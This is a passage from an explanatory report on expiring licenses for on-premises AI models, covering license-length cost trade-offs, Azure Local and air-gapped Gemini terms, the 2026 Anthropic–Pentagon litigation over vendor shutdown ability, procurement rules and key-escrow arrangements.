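The formula adds the customer's costs to the vendor's. The customer bears most of the cost of renewals and outages, while the vendor bears most of the harm from continued access. A customer who counted only their own costs would choose a perpetual license. A vendor that paid only $5,000 per renewal and ignored the customer's costs would choose about 115 days. The two have a reason to agree on the period with the lowest total cost only if the price depends on the license length, for example through a discount for shorter licenses. A buyer with a lot of bargaining power, such as a defense ministry, can negotiate a much longer period than that.

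Events also don't happen at random times. Customers often stop paying when a renewal is due and the license is about to end anyway. But a customer who plans to break the rules may wait until the day after a renewal to get the full period. If every event came right after a renewal, the expected harm would double and the best period in the first example would fall from 0.63 to 0.45 years.

Models also become obsolete. Suppose the customer moves to a new version every 18 months and the old one is then worthless to everybody. A single 18-month license leads to $112,500 of expected harm. Two nine-month licenses halve that to $56,250 but add a renewal at c = $70,000, so they cost more in total. In that case the vendor might as well let the license run for the life of the version.

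The model's biggest omission is that it treats c as fixed. Delivering each license 14 days early lowers c by leaving time for a second attempt, which favors shorter licenses. If the second attempt also fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the first, the chance of an outage per renewal falls to 0.0025%, and c drops from $70,000 to about $5,300. The best period is then about four months, and the total yearly cost falls from $118,000 to $36,000, even after counting the harm from the extra 14 days.

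If half the failures last longer than two weeks, c is still $37,500 and the best period is 0.87 years. A vendor that wants short licenses should therefore make renewals reliable first, including the contracts and approvals they depend on.

### Terms for Azure Local and Gemini

Microsoft offers its Azure Local cloud software in connected and disconnected forms, and accepts much less frequent contact from sites that can't connect. In the usual connected form, a site must synchronize with Azure at least once every 30 days, according to the *Azure Local FAQ*. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running, but the customer can't create new ones until the site reconnects.

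Microsoft licenses disconnected sites for a year at a time and charges monthly for each processor core. It also offers them a single two-month trial. The 30-day rule still applies to connected sites. A disconnected site sends registration data only when the customer sets it up or renews the license, presumably once a year. Microsoft's purchase instructions don't explain what stops working without a renewal. If the license file is valid for the whole term, a customer who stops paying after the second month could keep using the software for another ten months.

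For on-premises Gemini, Dell describes one license per server. That limits the number of machines and by itself sets no limit on time.

In its terms for air-gapped sites, Google relies on the customer to end access. Customers must stop using the software and delete all copies when their subscription ends. At the end of their order, government customers must delete or destroy any models they have received. The terms don't mention software that enforces these duties, although the product could contain some. Google would have trouble confirming the deletion from outside, especially since it allows customers to make a reasonable number of backup copies.

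Google also reserves the right to suspend a customer's use of its models immediately if the customer breaks the security rules. On an air-gapped site, Google may have to do that by letter or telephone. Customers can also buy the platform with Google's own staff running it, which would give Google more control.

Customers who run the platform themselves must install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice. They already have to carry software in and inspect it, so a license file of a few kilobytes could travel with an update. A shorter license period would add little work in bringing files in, but an outgoing renewal request would still need its own inspection.

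### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic fought in court over whether a vendor could interfere with a model that the military depends on. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using versions of Claude built for national-security customers since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

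Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and the company refused. On March 3, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon also canceled a $200 million contract, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working.

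Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation on broader grounds, arguing that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it couldn't do what the Pentagon feared. Mongan, Dunbar and colleagues (2026) told the appeals court in Washington in *Brief of Petitioner* that Anthropic has no ongoing access to a model once a partner has deployed it for military operations. According to the brief, the company can't see how the military uses the model or enforce its usage policy, and it can influence the model only before deployment. The government tests and approves each model before using it. Axios' *Anthropic* summarizes the filing as a claim that no "kill switch" exists in classified settings.

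Two courts reached different results. On August 27, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. The judge's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. The judge also noted that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

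On September 25, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges answered the point about the missing kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the military can't use models that remain "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes them.

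Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts but not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they apply different laws. The law in the San Francisco case defines the risk more narrowly, as sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

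The two sides disagreed about terms of use, training and trust, so any lesson for expiring licenses is an inference. Anthropic's main technical defense was that it couldn't shut down a deployed model. A vendor whose licenses expired every 30 days would find that harder to argue, because it could end access by withholding the next license. Vendors that want to sell to armies may therefore give up expiry so they can truthfully promise that they can't shut a model down.

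Even a perpetual license might not satisfy a buyer who agrees with the majority, because a military that holds one still depends on the vendor for the next version, and the vendor decides how to train it.

Longer licenses also give customers more time to replace a model. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. Suppose another customer needs 180 days to replace a model, and the vendor announces at a random point in the license term that it won't renew. A monthly license would always run out before the replacement is ready. An annual license would run out too early 49% of the time, and a three-year license 16% of the time.

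A vendor may also be unable to withhold a renewal from its own government. Before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. A government willing to do that could presumably also demand a license file.

### Procurement rules on automatic shutdown

US agencies often buy commercial software on the vendor's usual terms. Google offers them its air-gapped products on those terms, citing the federal and defense rules for commercial software. An agency that accepts them gets the same end date as a commercial customer such as a bank, unless it negotiates a different one.

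Other rules restrict what a vendor can do during a dispute. In 2018, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, barred vendors of commercial software from revoking or suspending an agency's rights unless the contract allows it. A vendor that believes the agency has broken the terms must make a legal claim and keep fulfilling the contract in the meantime.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law that only Virginia and Maryland adopted, allows a vendor to build in a restraint that stops the software when the agreed term ends. However, the section that permits this doesn't authorize the vendor to use the restraint as a remedy for breach of contract.

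A vendor can therefore defend an agreed expiry date much more easily than a shutdown during a dispute. Monthly licenses under a three-year contract fall in between. If the vendor withholds the tenth license because it suspects misuse, the customer can argue that the vendor has suspended rights that had more than two years left to run. A vendor that wants licenses shorter than the contract should write the renewal conditions into the contract.

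To avoid an outage like O2's, the customer can require the vendor to disclose every date or condition that could stop the software.

### Between a short license and a perpetual one

An AI vendor can adapt Broadcom's version limit by selling perpetual use of one version and putting an end date only on updates. A customer who has a dispute with the vendor then keeps a working model, though it slowly becomes outdated.

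This arrangement suits a model of modest abilities but not one that would be dangerous if stolen, because a thief could use it forever.

The two sides could also agree that a vendor who decides not to renew must issue a final 180-day license, which gives the customer time to switch. With the assumed r·h of $100,000, an extra 180 days after every event would cost the vendor about $49,000 a year. The contract can lower that cost by excluding theft and serious misuse. The vendor still has to deliver the final license, so a customer who doesn't trust the vendor would want it on site from the start, perhaps in encrypted form.

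The customer could store an encrypted license, valid for, say, one year, while an independent agent holds the code that unlocks it. This resembles the emergency license with a phone code, except that the code comes from the agent. The agent has no machine on which to use the license, and it releases the code only in situations that the contract lists, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or the vendor's failure to answer a renewal request within 14 days.

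If the vendor worries that an agent could be bribed, it can split the code k between two agents. It picks a random number s of the same length, gives s to one agent and gives k ⊕ s to the other, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Each number alone looks random, but combining them gives s ⊕ (k ⊕ s) = k.

The agent's country also matters. An agent in the vendor's country has to obey the same export ban as the vendor. An agent in the customer's country may have to hand over the code if that country's government orders it to. The vendor could also break its own country's export law by arranging in advance for the code to be released during a ban. A third-party key therefore works well if the vendor goes bankrupt or a delivery is lost, but it does not reliably protect the customer from interference by a foreign government.
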